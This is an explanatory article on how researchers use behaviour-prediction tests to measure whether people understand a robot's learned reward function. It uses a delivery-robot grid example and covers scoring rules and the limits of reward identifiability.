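# Testing whether people understand a robot's learned objective by asking them to predict its behaviour

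## What does a prediction test ask, and why use one?

A prediction test measures how well a person understands a robot by having them predict what it will do in a situation they have not seen it handle. The person first watches the robot act a few times or gets some other explanation of it. They then draw, pick or describe the behaviour they expect in the new situation, and the researcher compares their answer with what the robot does.

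Researchers use these tests mainly for robots that learn their task. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a person teaching a robot arm to assemble a chair. An older arm would record the person's motion and replay it with slight changes. A learning arm should watch someone insert one leg and then add the others by itself, moving in ways nobody showed it, so the teacher can no longer be sure what it will do next. Habibian and colleagues describe a gap between what the robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned. A prediction test is one way to measure that gap.

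### Rewards, features and weights

In the cases covered here, the robot has learned a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a value to what the robot does. The robot then looks for the behaviour with the highest total value.

The running example is a delivery robot, simplified from one that Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used in their experiments. It carries a package across a grid of cells, some of them muddy. Each step costs it 1, and entering a mud cell costs 3 more. (The original robot also earns a reward for recharging its battery, which the example leaves out.)

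Steps and mud cells are the *features*, the things this reward counts. Each feature has a *weight*, which fixes how much it counts: −1 for a step, −3 for a mud cell. If φ is the list of counts for a route and w is the list of weights, the reward of the route is

R = w · φ

where the dot means "multiply each count by its weight and add up the results". For the delivery robot that comes to R = (−1 × steps) + (−3 × mud cells).

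The formula is linear, so a second mud cell adds the same penalty as the first. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* that this loses no generality, because the features themselves can be as complicated as one likes. But somebody has to know what the features are. Huang and colleagues assume that their human observers know them, and Lee and colleagues told their participants. The person in these experiments has to work out only how much each feature counts.

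A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions the robot goes through in one situation, which for the delivery robot is a route from start to destination. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in every state, including the cells outside that route. Both are different from the reward function. If someone moves the mud, the reward weights stay fixed, but the robot has to plan again because the best route may change.

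Writing the weights down by hand often fails. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why using the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, closeness to the curb, the number of lane changes and more. Both could drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well. They instead had the machine infer a reward from watching an expert. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had described as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

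A robot can use inverse reinforcement learning to learn its objective from a person. A person who watches the trained robot may do something similar. For example, they might see it walk around a puddle and conclude that its objective penalises mud. Prediction tests examine the person's inference, not the robot's.

The robot's inference can go wrong, though, so the *learned objective* (the reward function the robot has acquired) needs a separate name from the objective its teacher intended. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward. It guarantees performance close to the expert's by matching the expert's average feature counts. A robot can therefore perform about as well as its teacher in the setting where it learned, but with different reward weights. The difference may only show up later. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* warns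 that a learned reward may lead to very different behaviour if the environment changes even slightly.

### One question, worked through

Suppose the destination is five steps straight ahead, with one mud cell on the way. Going around the mud adds two steps. The person watches the robot take the detour.

For the test, the researcher widens the mud into a strip three cells across. The strip is still one cell deep, so the direct route still enters one mud cell, but going around now adds four steps. The researcher then asks which way the robot will go.

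| Situation | Route | Steps | Mud cells | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | straight through | 5 | 1 | −8 |
| Demonstration | around | 7 | 0 | −7 |
| Test | straight through | 5 | 1 | −8 |
| Test | around | 9 | 0 | −9 |

It goes through the mud. A person who took away "the robot avoids mud" from the demonstration will answer "around" and be wrong.

That person's mistake is reasonable, because the demonstration shows only that entering a mud cell is penalised at least as much as taking two steps. A robot with a mud weight of −10 would have behaved the same way, so the demonstration puts no upper limit on the penalty. Lee and colleagues expect this mistake, so they have their robot also demonstrate a case like the second one, from which the person can learn that the penalty has an upper limit. Whether a wrong answer counts against someone's understanding depends on what they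 had the chance to learn.

The correct answer also depends on whose objective the researcher scores against, and a prediction test uses the robot's. Say the owner cares a lot about clean packages and would have set the mud weight at −6. By the owner's weights, the direct route in the test is worth −11 and the detour −9, so the robot ought to go around. The correct answer is still "through the mud", because the robot will act on the weights it learned. Someone who answers "around" because a good delivery robot would do that gets no credit, since they have described the intended objective rather than the learned one.

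It is useful to score predictions against what the robot will actually do, even when that behaviour is undesirable. An owner who expects the robot to go through the mud can do something about it before the packages get muddy, while one who describes the ideal robot won't discover the problem until delivery.

People need to be told to predict what the robot will do, not what they think it should do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test on a language model, which they presented to participants as a "robot" answering yes/no questions. They explicitly told participants to predict the robot's answer to a follow-up question rather than give their own view of the correct answer.

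The scoring also assumes that the robot plans well. The researcher compares the person's answer with the robot's behaviour, which otherwise may not reflect its reward. If a robot walks through mud, its reward might penalise mud only lightly, or it might have failed to find the way around. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* raises the same ambiguity for engineers who judge a learned reward by watching a policy trained on it. Huang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues avoid it by using simulated robots that always take the best trajectory under their own reward. Real robots don't always plan this well, so a person could understand a real robot's reward perfectly and still score badly.

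### Why ask for a prediction?

Huang and colleagues make the main argument against asking people what the weights are. They say users need "an implicit representation of what drives the robot's behavior", meaning a qualitative grasp of the trade-offs, and don't need to write the objective down or even assign the correct reward to a given behaviour. Their example is a passenger in a self-driving car that has to change lanes quickly before a right turn. The car brakes suddenly and merges behind another vehicle. A passenger who knows that this car values safety far above efficiency would expect the braking, while one who doesn't know the car may be frightened.

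The argument for a prediction test is that a robot's behaviour in any situation follows from the reward function it optimises, so a person with a good mental model of that function can anticipate what the robot will do in situations new to both of them. Users want to be able to do this because it makes riding in an autonomous car or working next to a robot arm more comfortable and easier to coordinate. It therefore makes sense to test this ability directly.

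Abbeel and Ng admitted that they couldn't confidently write down the weights behind good driving, even though they are competent drivers. A passenger's failure to write down the weights behind a car's driving therefore tells us very little about whether the passenger understands it. Huang and colleagues also considered asking participants to drive the way they thought the car would, but rejected the idea because people find it harder to drive like somebody else than like themselves. Instead, they showed participants possible trajectories and asked which one was the car's.

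A prediction test fits a passenger's needs better than an engineer's. Implicit understanding is probably enough for a passenger, but it may not be enough for everyone Lee and colleagues have in mind, including an engineer certifying a delivery robot's navigation policy. An engineer who can predict that the robot will cross the strip of mud, but can't say why, knows there is a problem. To fix it, they would also need to know that the cause is a mud weight that's too small, rather than a step cost that's too large or an error in the map.

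### Why the situation has to be new

The test situation must be a *held-out scenario*, one in which the person has not seen the robot act. If the researcher reused a demonstration, the person could answer from memory, and the score would measure recall rather than understanding.

The delivery robot shows how a new situation can separate recall from understanding. If the person has seen both cases in the table, they have watched the robot detour around the single mud cell and walk straight through the wide strip. The researcher then makes the wide strip two cells deep, so that going around still adds four steps. Someone working from memory would predict that the robot goes straight through, because the strip is wide. Someone who has understood the trade-off knows that crossing one mud cell is as bad for the robot as between two and four extra steps, so crossing two is as bad as between four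 and eight, and the four-step detour is better. The robot does go around (−9 against −11), which the person could work out from the two demonstrations together, although neither showed it directly.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found three earlier experiments on predicting the output of machine-learning models that tested people on the same items used to explain the model. With this overlap, the explanation can give away the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore separated explained items from test items, and the *ConSim* protocol (2025) also uses different samples for its learning and evaluation phases.

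People can answer some held-out test cases from memory. For example, a mirror image of the first demonstration would count as held-out, but a person could still predict the robot's behaviour by remembering the original.

### The parallel with simulatability

Hase and Bansal's experiments belong to machine-learning interpretability, the field that tries to make models understandable to people, and did not involve robots. Researchers in that field call the idea of testing understanding by prediction *simulatability*. The word's meaning has changed over time, and the change matters for robots too.

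*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes simulatability as a form of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. This might be possible for a short decision tree but not for a huge one. A person who simulates a model in this sense must know how it works, because they are running it by hand.

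In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) turned simulation into an experiment on people. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, "regardless of the true output". Scoring predictions against a robot's learned objective follows the same rule. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal later replaced this task with one that is easier to run, in which people predict the model's output for an edited input. They call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs.

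Hase and Bansal's definition no longer mentions the parameters. Only the answer counts, and the person can reach it however they like. Hase and Bansal still take success to indicate that the person understands why the model produces its outputs. That would follow almost automatically from Lipton's definition, but under theirs it needs an argument. Prediction tests for robots need one too. Huang and colleagues argue that someone who understands the reward can predict the robot's behaviour, but interpreting a test score requires the reverse inference, from prediction to understanding.

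### How prediction and understanding come apart

The inference from correct predictions back to understanding can fail because there are other ways to predict correctly. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, where language models stood in for human participants and had to predict the outputs of text classifiers. In one condition, the language models received a description of the task and the names of the classes, but no examples or explanation of the classifier's behaviour. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so always giving the true label would have scored only 0.5. To score above 0.7, they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors, apparently just by attempting the task themselves.

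These were not people, and a text classifier is not a robot, so the numbers don't carry over. But people can take the same shortcut. A person can ask "what would I do here?" and predict the delivery robot correctly whenever it happens to act sensibly. Huang and colleagues suspected that their participants might instead have been learning the car's policy directly, rather than inferring its reward. Even a person who does infer a reward may infer the wrong one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many reward functions can produce the same observed behaviour.

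A wrong prediction doesn't prove that someone misunderstands the reward either, because they also have to work out the best behaviour in their head. Lee and colleagues considered just giving people the reward's numerical weights, but argued that it can be hard to get from those to the best behaviour, particularly when there are many features or when a feature is as hard to define as "aggressiveness" in driving. They cite an experiment by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan which suggests that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany the numbers. For example, someone may know the delivery robot's whole reward, having read that each step subtracts 1 and each mud cell subtracts 3 more, but still miscount and predict the wrong route on a large map with a dozen patches of mud.

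## How are predictions collected and scored?

How much a person has to plan in their head depends on how the researcher asks for a prediction. Someone who would miscount the steps on a crowded map may still recognise the robot's route when they see it among others. The form of the question also determines how much the researcher can learn from a wrong answer.

### Response formats

In a multiple-choice test, participants pick the trajectory they think the robot would take from several options. In a study by Huang and colleagues, for example, they chose between four trajectories of a self-driving car. Participants only have to compare the options, so someone who plans badly can still show that they understand the trade-off in the robot's objective.

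The wrong options determine what the test can detect. If the delivery robot's options are the direct route and the detour, the answer only shows whether the person expects the robot to take that detour to avoid the mud. To learn more, the researcher must add routes that would be best under other mud penalties. The format also hides any expectation that isn't on the list, because a person who thinks the robot will turn back still has to pick one of the options. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

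Researchers can also ask people to predict a single action. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) showed people what an agent did in some situations and asked what it would do next in others. This is quick, so a researcher can ask about many situations, but one action is only a small part of a plan. Suppose the mud is three steps ahead of the delivery robot. A person who thinks it will walk through and a person who thinks it will swerve at the last moment will both answer "forward". A question about the cell just before the mud would distinguish these two people, but the answer "left" still wouldn't show how long a detour the person thinks the robot would accept.

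Drawing the whole trajectory demands the most of participants, because they have no options to choose from. Lee and colleagues used this format in their 2022 experiment, and Lee, Simmons and Admoni used it in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024). A wrong route is also informative. In the 2024 experiment, the teaching program compared each wrong answer during the lessons with the best route and turned the difference into a constraint on the reward weights. If someone draws a four-step detour around a single mud cell, they seem to believe that the penalty for crossing the mud is at least as large as the penalty for taking four steps.

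Different wrong routes can also point to the same belief. In an example from *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), two participants' routes cut through the mud in different places but have equal numbers of steps and mud cells. Both routes make sense for someone who thinks the robot is penalised less for mud than for two steps. However, inferring a belief from a route only works if the person didn't miscount.

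In *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) had 22 participants each complete ten trials predicting a robot's movements in two simulated scenes. In the highway scene, a robot car and a human-driven car travelled in parallel lanes and either could merge. In the obstacle scene, a robot and a human each headed for one of four goals. In every trial, participants watched four complete interactions and then five to seven timesteps of another. They then predicted the robot's next three actions from each of five starting positions.

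Parekh and colleagues wanted a model that a robot could use to predict what people expect of it. They compared the participants' forecasts with those of two models trained on the same simulated interactions. One model sorted the robot's behaviour into a few discrete patterns, such as merging left. The other, a standard variational autoencoder, described behaviour on a continuous scale. The discrete model's forecasts were closer to the participants' in both scenes (p < 0.01). Parekh and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that people recognise a general manoeuvre and extrapolate roughly from it.

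That support is only suggestive, because the study tested one rival model with 22 people. The study also does not show how often people were right, because it measured how far a model's predictions were from people's predictions, not how far people's predictions were from the robot's behaviour.

A short forecast can show whether someone has recognised the manoeuvre in progress, but not whether they know the reason for it. A person who has watched a car drift left for six timesteps can forecast three more without knowing how the car weighs speed against safety. The test would better measure understanding of the objective if the clip stopped before the robot had committed to a manoeuvre.

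Finally, a researcher can ask participants to predict whether the robot will succeed at a task. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how people judge this for household chores. This prediction matters to an owner deciding whether to let a robot arm put away a vase, and can show whether the owner knows what the robot is bad at.

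But a person can predict whether a robot will succeed without understanding its objective. The delivery robot gets the package to its destination whether it goes through the mud or around it, so a person can correctly answer "yes" every time without knowing that mud matters. A robot that has learned exactly the objective its owner intended can also still drop the vase, so a person who understands that objective can wrongly predict success.

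### Making the answer key

If the robot has an explicit reward function, the researcher can compute the right answer by planning with the learned weights:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of w · φ(ξ)

Here ξ is any trajectory the robot could take in the test situation, φ(ξ) is its list of feature counts, and ξ* is the trajectory with the highest reward. Huang et al. and Lee et al. used ξ* as the answer key. For a single-action test, the key is the action the robot's policy gives for that state.

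Often there is more than one best trajectory. To get around a single mud cell, the delivery robot can pass on the left or the right and step aside early or late. All of these seven-step routes are worth −7. If the researcher accepts only the route the planner outputs, a person who understands the reward perfectly may be marked wrong by chance.

Lage and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out grid-world states in which several actions were optimal. In their 2022 experiment, Lee and colleagues instead gave the point for any optimal trajectory. That works well when the tied routes differ only in going left or right, but less well when they make different trade-offs. Suppose the mud is two cells deep and going around it takes six extra steps, so that the robot's penalty is 6 either way. Someone who thinks the penalty for each mud cell is 2 will predict the direct route, and someone who thinks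 it is 10 will predict the detour. Both get the point even though the true penalty is 3. It's better to leave out questions like this.

Some robots have no explicit reward function to plan with. Sheidlower and colleagues studied robot foundation models, general-purpose models that let a robot attempt many different tasks on request. Many of these models turn instructions and camera images directly into movements. To find out what such a robot will do, a researcher has to run it or use recordings of someone else's runs.

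Sheidlower and colleagues took 16 tasks from three published evaluations, with the success rates and videos of the robot arms at work. The tasks included closing an oven door and moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. For each task, participants saw a description, a still image and some combination of four kinds of information:

- the robot's estimate of its success rate
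- the robot's estimate of how it was most likely to fail
- its actual success rate on a similar task
- an actual failure on a similar task

The "estimates" were the measured results for the task, presented as if the robot had produced them. After answering, participants watched the robot succeed or fail. The researchers drew the outcome at random according to the measured success rate, so a robot that had succeeded in four out of five attempts had an 80% chance of succeeding on screen.

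One study inferred participants' predictions from how far they agreed that they were confident of the robot's success. It counted "agree" or "strongly agree" as a prediction of success, and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved accuracy, to 61.9%. The actual success rate on a similar task didn't, although 84% of participants called it useful.

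Participants were right 61.9% of the time. Someone who predicted success for every task could expect to do slightly better, since the robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average. Going by the success rates that Sheidlower and colleagues list, someone who knew every rate and always predicted the more likely outcome would be right about 76% of the time. Participants who saw the estimate knew these rates. Some of the shortfall may come from counting "neutral" as a prediction of failure, since a person who ticks it may not be predicting anything.

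Nobody could expect to score 100% on this test, because the outcomes were partly random. The same limit applies when people predict any robot that sometimes acts at random. If the delivery robot took the detour on seven runs out of ten, a person who understood it perfectly would still be wrong on three of them if asked to predict each run separately. The researcher can report the best achievable score next to the actual one, or ask people how many times out of ten the robot will take the detour and compare their answers with how often it does so over many runs.

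### Scoring the answers

The simplest rule is exact match. If ξ̂ is the predicted trajectory and R is the robot's reward, then

score = 1 if R(ξ̂) = R(ξ*), and 0 otherwise

which accepts any tied trajectory. In the 2022 experiment by Lee and colleagues, which had 216 participants, the average share of optimal answers was 0.86 on easy tests, 0.71 on medium ones and 0.40 on hard ones. These numbers are easy to read, but a near miss counts the same as a wild guess. Narayan warns that right-or-wrong scoring may be too coarse for this reason, and also reports regret.

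*Regret* is the reward the robot would lose, by its own reward function, if it followed the predicted trajectory instead of its best one:

regret = R(ξ*) − R(ξ̂) = w · (φ(ξ*) − φ(ξ̂))

When the delivery robot faces the wide strip of mud, its best route goes straight through, with a penalty of 3. The four-step detour has a penalty of 4, so predicting it gives a regret of 1. If the strip is wider still and the detour takes six extra steps, the detour's penalty is 6, compared with 3 for the mud, and predicting it gives a regret of 3.

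Someone who believes that the robot never enters mud will make both mistakes, and their regret will be three times as large on the second question even though their belief is the same. Regret therefore depends on the test situation as well as on the misunderstanding, and a few questions where wrong answers produce high regret can dominate an average. Regret also doesn't show the direction of the error. Where the detour takes only two steps, a person who predicts the direct route picks one with a total penalty of 3 instead of 2, which is again a regret of 1. This person underestimates how strongly the robot avoids mud, while the person who predicted the four-step detour overestimates it.

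Regret also depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes every regret ten times as large without changing the robot's behaviour. Lee and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the squares of the weights to add up to 1. When the delivery robot's weights, including the one for recharging, are scaled this way, each wasted step adds about 0.21 to the regret.

In the 2024 experiment, Lee and colleagues found a mean regret of 0.24 among people who received tests, feedback and extra teaching, compared with 0.42 among people who only watched demonstrations. A lower mean could reflect fewer mistakes or smaller ones, so it is useful to report the share of optimal answers as well.

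A researcher can also measure how far the predicted trajectory lies from the real one. One formula averages the distance between the two positions at each moment:

d = (1/T) × Σ ‖s_t − ŝ_t‖

where s_t is the robot's actual position at time t, ŝ_t is the predicted one, and T is the number of timesteps. Huang and colleagues used this distance in a model of how people learn from examples, not to score answers, but it could do either job.

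Distance and regret can rank the same predictions differently. Put the single mud cell three steps from the start of the five-step route, and suppose the robot passes it on the left, stepping aside at the last moment. If a route that finishes early counts as waiting at the destination, the scores are:

| Prediction | Optimal? | Regret | Mean distance in cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| around on the left | yes | 0 | 0 |
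| around on the right | yes | 0 | 0.86 |
| straight through the mud | no | 1 | 0.75 |

If predictions are scored by their distance from the robot's actual path, a person who expects the robot to walk through the mud scores better than one who expects it to go around on the other side. That ranking may be right for someone standing next to the robot, who needs to know where it will be. But it is backwards as a measure of whether people understand the reward, because only the second person expected the robot to avoid the mud.

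Huang and colleagues also describe a coarser distance, which treats two trajectories as the same if they follow the same strategy, such as merging ahead of another car. With this distance as the score, people would not lose points for predicting a detour on the wrong side if the researcher grouped left and right detours together. But the score would also count a merge that leaves plenty of room and one that barely misses the other car as the same answer.

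Parekh and colleagues instead measured direction, scoring error as the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between two predicted movements. The error runs from 0 for parallel movements to 2 for opposite ones. Since only the angle counts, a forecast with the right heading at half the speed gets a perfect score, which would be a serious flaw in a test of whether someone expects a car to brake.

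The last rule takes the person's confidence into account. Huang and colleagues had participants rate their confidence from 1 to 7 and scored each answer as

score = c if the answer is right, and −c if it is wrong

where c is the confidence rating for the chosen trajectory. The reasoning is that people who are wrong had better not be sure of themselves. If a person has probability p of being right, their expected score is

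p × c − (1 − p) × c = c(2p − 1)

The expected score is linear in the confidence rating c. If the probability of being right, p, is above one half, the expected score rises with c, so the best rating is 7; if p is below one half, the best rating is 1. A person who is right 60% of the time expects 0.8 points per question by always rating 4, and 1.4 by always rating 7. People can therefore expect to score higher by giving extreme ratings than by giving honest ones.

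Participants who don't know the scoring rule have no reason to exaggerate their confidence, but the score still depends on how confident they tend to be as well as on how well they understand the car. Suppose two people are each right three times out of four, so their accuracy is the same. If one habitually rates their confidence at 7 and the other at 4, their expected scores are 3.5 and 2.

Researchers can report accuracy and confidence separately, as Lee and colleagues did in 2022. Alternatively, they can ask people for the probability q that their answer is right and apply the Brier score, a penalty of (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. People minimise their expected penalty by stating their actual confidence.

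## How much does a correct prediction reveal about the reward?

A person can get a perfect score under any of these rules, including the Brier score, and still have the wrong reward in mind. A correct prediction shows at most that the reward they have in mind leads to the same behaviour as the robot's reward in that situation, and many different rewards can do that.

### Which rewards fit a behaviour?

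*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) defines the *behaviour equivalence class* of a policy as the set of reward functions under which that policy is optimal. Similarly, the class of a single demonstration is the set of reward weights under which the robot's demonstrated behaviour is optimal in that situation.

To find the class, suppose the robot takes the trajectory ξ* when it could have taken another trajectory ξ. If the robot always takes the best trajectory, ξ* must earn at least as much as ξ:

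w · φ(ξ*) ≥ w · φ(ξ)

Moving everything to one side gives

w · (φ(ξ*) − φ(ξ)) ≥ 0

The part in brackets is a list of differences in feature counts, which anyone can read off the map, so the inequality restricts only the weights. With two features, every pair of weights is a point on a plane. The pairs that satisfy the inequality lie on one side of a straight line through the origin, a region called a *half-space*. Each alternative trajectory adds another inequality, and the class is the set of weights that satisfy all of them. Brown and Niekum credit the version of this result for whole policies to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

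When the delivery robot detours around the single mud cell, it takes 7 steps and enters no mud. The direct route has 5 steps and one mud cell, so the differences are +2 steps and −1 mud cell:

2 × w_step − w_mud ≥ 0

With the step weight at −1, the mud weight must be −2 or lower, so the mud penalty is at least 2. When the robot later doesn't take the four-step detour, the differences are −4 steps and +1 mud cell, and the same calculation gives a penalty of at most 4. The penalty is therefore between 2 and 4, excluding the endpoints, where the robot would have no preference between the routes.

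These limits describe what an ideal observer could conclude. Brown and Niekum generate the alternatives by changing one action at a time and letting the robot continue optimally from there. Lee and colleagues doubt that people reason this way about a demonstration. They expect people to compare the robot's route with the one they predicted it would take, such as a complete detour around the mud. Someone who never thinks of the detour learns nothing from the robot not taking it.

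The same reasoning applies to a participant's answers. If someone plans from a reward and predicts correctly, their reward weights must be among those that produce the correct answer. Lee and colleagues rate a question as easier when more of the rewards a person might plausibly believe in produce the correct answer. If nearly all of them do, the question is easy, but a correct answer reveals very little about which reward the person believes in.

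### Differences that behaviour cannot show

Some differences between rewards never affect what the robot does. For example, a person who has only the scale of the weights wrong, and thinks the delivery robot loses 2 per step and 6 per mud cell, will always predict it correctly.

Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious case in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the robot the change in potential whenever it moves from s to s′:

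extra reward = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

(If the robot discounts future rewards, Φ(s′) must be multiplied by the discount factor.) This is called *potential-based shaping*. If the potential is minus the distance to the destination, the delivery robot gains 1 for every step closer and loses 1 for every step away. The destination is five steps from the start, so every route that reaches it gains exactly 5 overall. The direct route goes from −8 to −3 and the detour from −7 to −2, so the detour still wins by 1. A person who believes that the robot earns points for getting closer is wrong about the reward but will never mispredict its route.

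Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than positive rescaling and shaping may make a different policy optimal.

The third standard ambiguity is the reward that is zero everywhere. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that every policy is optimal under this reward, so it fits anything the robot does. This complicates inverse reinforcement learning, although fixing the scale of the weights, as Lee and colleagues do, also rules out that reward. It's less of a problem for a prediction test, because someone who thinks the robot's reward is zero everywhere has no basis for predicting its behaviour, even though no behaviour could prove them wrong.

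More data doesn't necessarily help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data. The kind of data matters more. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that sometimes choose worse actions, but take an action less often the worse it is. How often the agent takes each action shows how much better one action is than another. An observer can recover the reward up to a constant if they see the agent act on the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

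The delivery robot always takes a best route, so each observation shows only which of two routes is better, not by how much. Varying the environment still helps. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity about the reward. Telling people the features also helps, because someone who knows that only steps and mud count has no reason to consider a bonus for getting closer. They only have to work out the ratio between the two weights.

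*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a source of data as a function that maps each reward to an output, and groups together the rewards with the same output. For a prediction test, the output is the answer key. If two rewards have the same answer key, the test can't show which one a person believes the robot learned, however many people take it.

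### A wrong penalty that predicts correctly

Suppose someone believes that the mud penalty is 2.5 instead of 3. On the robot's grid, leaving the direct route and coming back always adds an even number of steps. With one mud cell in the way, the robot therefore takes a detour that adds two steps, but crosses the mud if the detour would add four or more. It would do the same with any penalty between 2 and 4, so this person would predict its behaviour correctly on a test of a hundred maps with one mud cell each.

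Two mud cells don't expose the error either. The robot's penalty for crossing them is 6, and the person thinks it is 5. With either penalty, the robot should take a four-step detour but not an eight-step one. Under the robot's actual penalty, a six-step detour ties with crossing the mud, so the person's answer, "straight through", is also marked correct.

The person's error first shows up in their prediction when the direct path crosses three mud cells and the detour takes eight steps. The robot goes around because the penalty is 9 for crossing and 8 for the detour. The person thinks the penalty for crossing is 7.5, so they predict that the robot will go straight through.

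Larger numbers of mud cells narrow the range of penalties that fit the robot's behaviour:

| Mud cells on the direct route | Longest detour it takes | Shortest detour it refuses | Mud penalty lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 steps | 4 steps | 2 and 4 |
| 3 | 8 steps | 10 steps | 2.67 and 3.33 |
| 5 | 14 steps | 16 steps | 2.8 and 3.2 |

For any odd number k of mud cells, the limits are 3 − 1/k and 3 + 1/k. If a person is reasoning from a penalty and predicts correctly on both sides of the limit with five mud cells, they must have the penalty right to within 0.2.

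Ties make poor test questions but can be very good demonstrations. If the robot crosses two mud cells on one run and takes the six-step detour on the next, the two routes must be worth the same to it, so the penalty must be exactly 3. Brown and Niekum point out that showing two optimal actions from the same state turns a pair of inequalities into an equation.

People's estimates of a robot's reward weights suggest that they can predict its behaviour well while misjudging the weights. In the 2024 experiment by Lee, Simmons and Admoni, participants guessed the weights after making their predictions. Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, reports that 28 of the 68 people given remedial lessons on their own mistakes got the signs wrong for the delivery robot, for example by treating a penalty as a reward. Yet this group's mean regret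 in predicting that robot was only 0.16. These figures don't show whether the people with the wrong signs were also the ones who predicted well, and some may have misunderstood an unfamiliar question about numbers.

### When does a rule of thumb count as understanding?

A person might have no penalty in mind, only the rule that the robot takes detours of at most two extra steps. On maps with one mud cell, this rule gives the same predictions as the reward. It's not obvious whether this person knows the reward.

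One view is that they know everything worth knowing if they only ever meet such maps. Brown and Niekum make this idea precise for learners that acquire weights. They measure a learner's error by its regret, meaning how much of the teacher's reward it loses by acting on its own weights. They prove that this regret is zero for any weights in the policy's equivalence class, except weights that make all states equally good. Someone who believed the penalty was 2.5 could take over the delivery round and lose no reward on maps with one mud cell, and so could someone who followed the two-step rule.

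This view also doesn't require people to know things they couldn't have learned from the evidence. However long a person watched the robot on those maps, they couldn't work out whether the penalty is 2.5 or 3, so it would be odd to count that as a failure to understand.

The opposing view is that someone who understands the robot's objective should still predict correctly when the situation changes. The two-step rule predicts that the robot will walk through two mud cells rather than take a four-step detour, but the robot takes the detour. The person who believes the penalty is 2.5 per mud cell predicts this correctly, because they can work out the effect of a second cell from the penalty but not from the rule.

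The robot's abilities can change too. Suppose an upgrade lets it move diagonally, with each diagonal move counting as one step. Before the upgrade, it walked straight through the strip of mud three cells wide, which lies three steps into its five-step route, because going around added four steps. Now it can curve around the end of the strip and still arrive in five, so it goes around, although the reward hasn't changed. Someone who had learned "it walks through wide strips" will predict the wrong route, but someone who knows the penalties can work out the new one without ever having seen the robot move diagonally.

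The two-step rule also gets this case right, since a detour with no extra steps is short. A rule about steps holds up better after the upgrade than a rule about the width of the mud, because the reward depends on the number of steps. If the person refines the rule to "it accepts about two and a half extra steps per mud cell", they have stated a mud penalty of 2.5 in other words, so there is no sharp line between a good enough rule of thumb and a belief about the reward.

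Requiring a belief about the reward to predict correctly in every environment would be too strict. A person who thinks the penalty per mud cell is 2.99 instead of 3 will be wrong about a map with 101 mud cells and a detour of 302 steps, because the total penalty for crossing is 303 and they think it is 301.99. Nobody would say that this person doesn't understand the robot. The 1999 result shows that only rescaling and shaping the reward leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment, so anyone who defines understanding as still predicting correctly when the environment changes has to say which changes count.

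The disagreement is therefore mostly about the range of situations. An owner with one small garden may need only the two-step rule, while an engineer certifying the robot for unfamiliar terrain needs something that still works with deeper mud and new ways of moving. A claim that someone understands the reward should state the range of situations it covers. A range that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow, because people want to understand a learned reward mainly for situations they haven't seen yet.

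### Knowing the weights and still predicting wrongly

People can also know the reward and fail to work out the behaviour. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, ran an experiment in which planning was the main difficulty, though participants judged a robot's route rather than predicting it. They saw a map of a building and a delivery robot's proposed route, along with its travel time, expected number of collisions and intrusiveness. They were also given prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and had to say whether the route was the best available at those prices. In half of the scenarios it was, and in the others the robot had planned with different priorities.

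All 106 participants had passed a qualification test on applying the prices. During the experiment they also calculated the cost of each proposed route, with a calculator if they liked. Sukkerd and colleagues excluded 7 of them for invalid answers. The remaining 99 could calculate a route's cost, but to reject the robot's proposal they had to find a cheaper route themselves.

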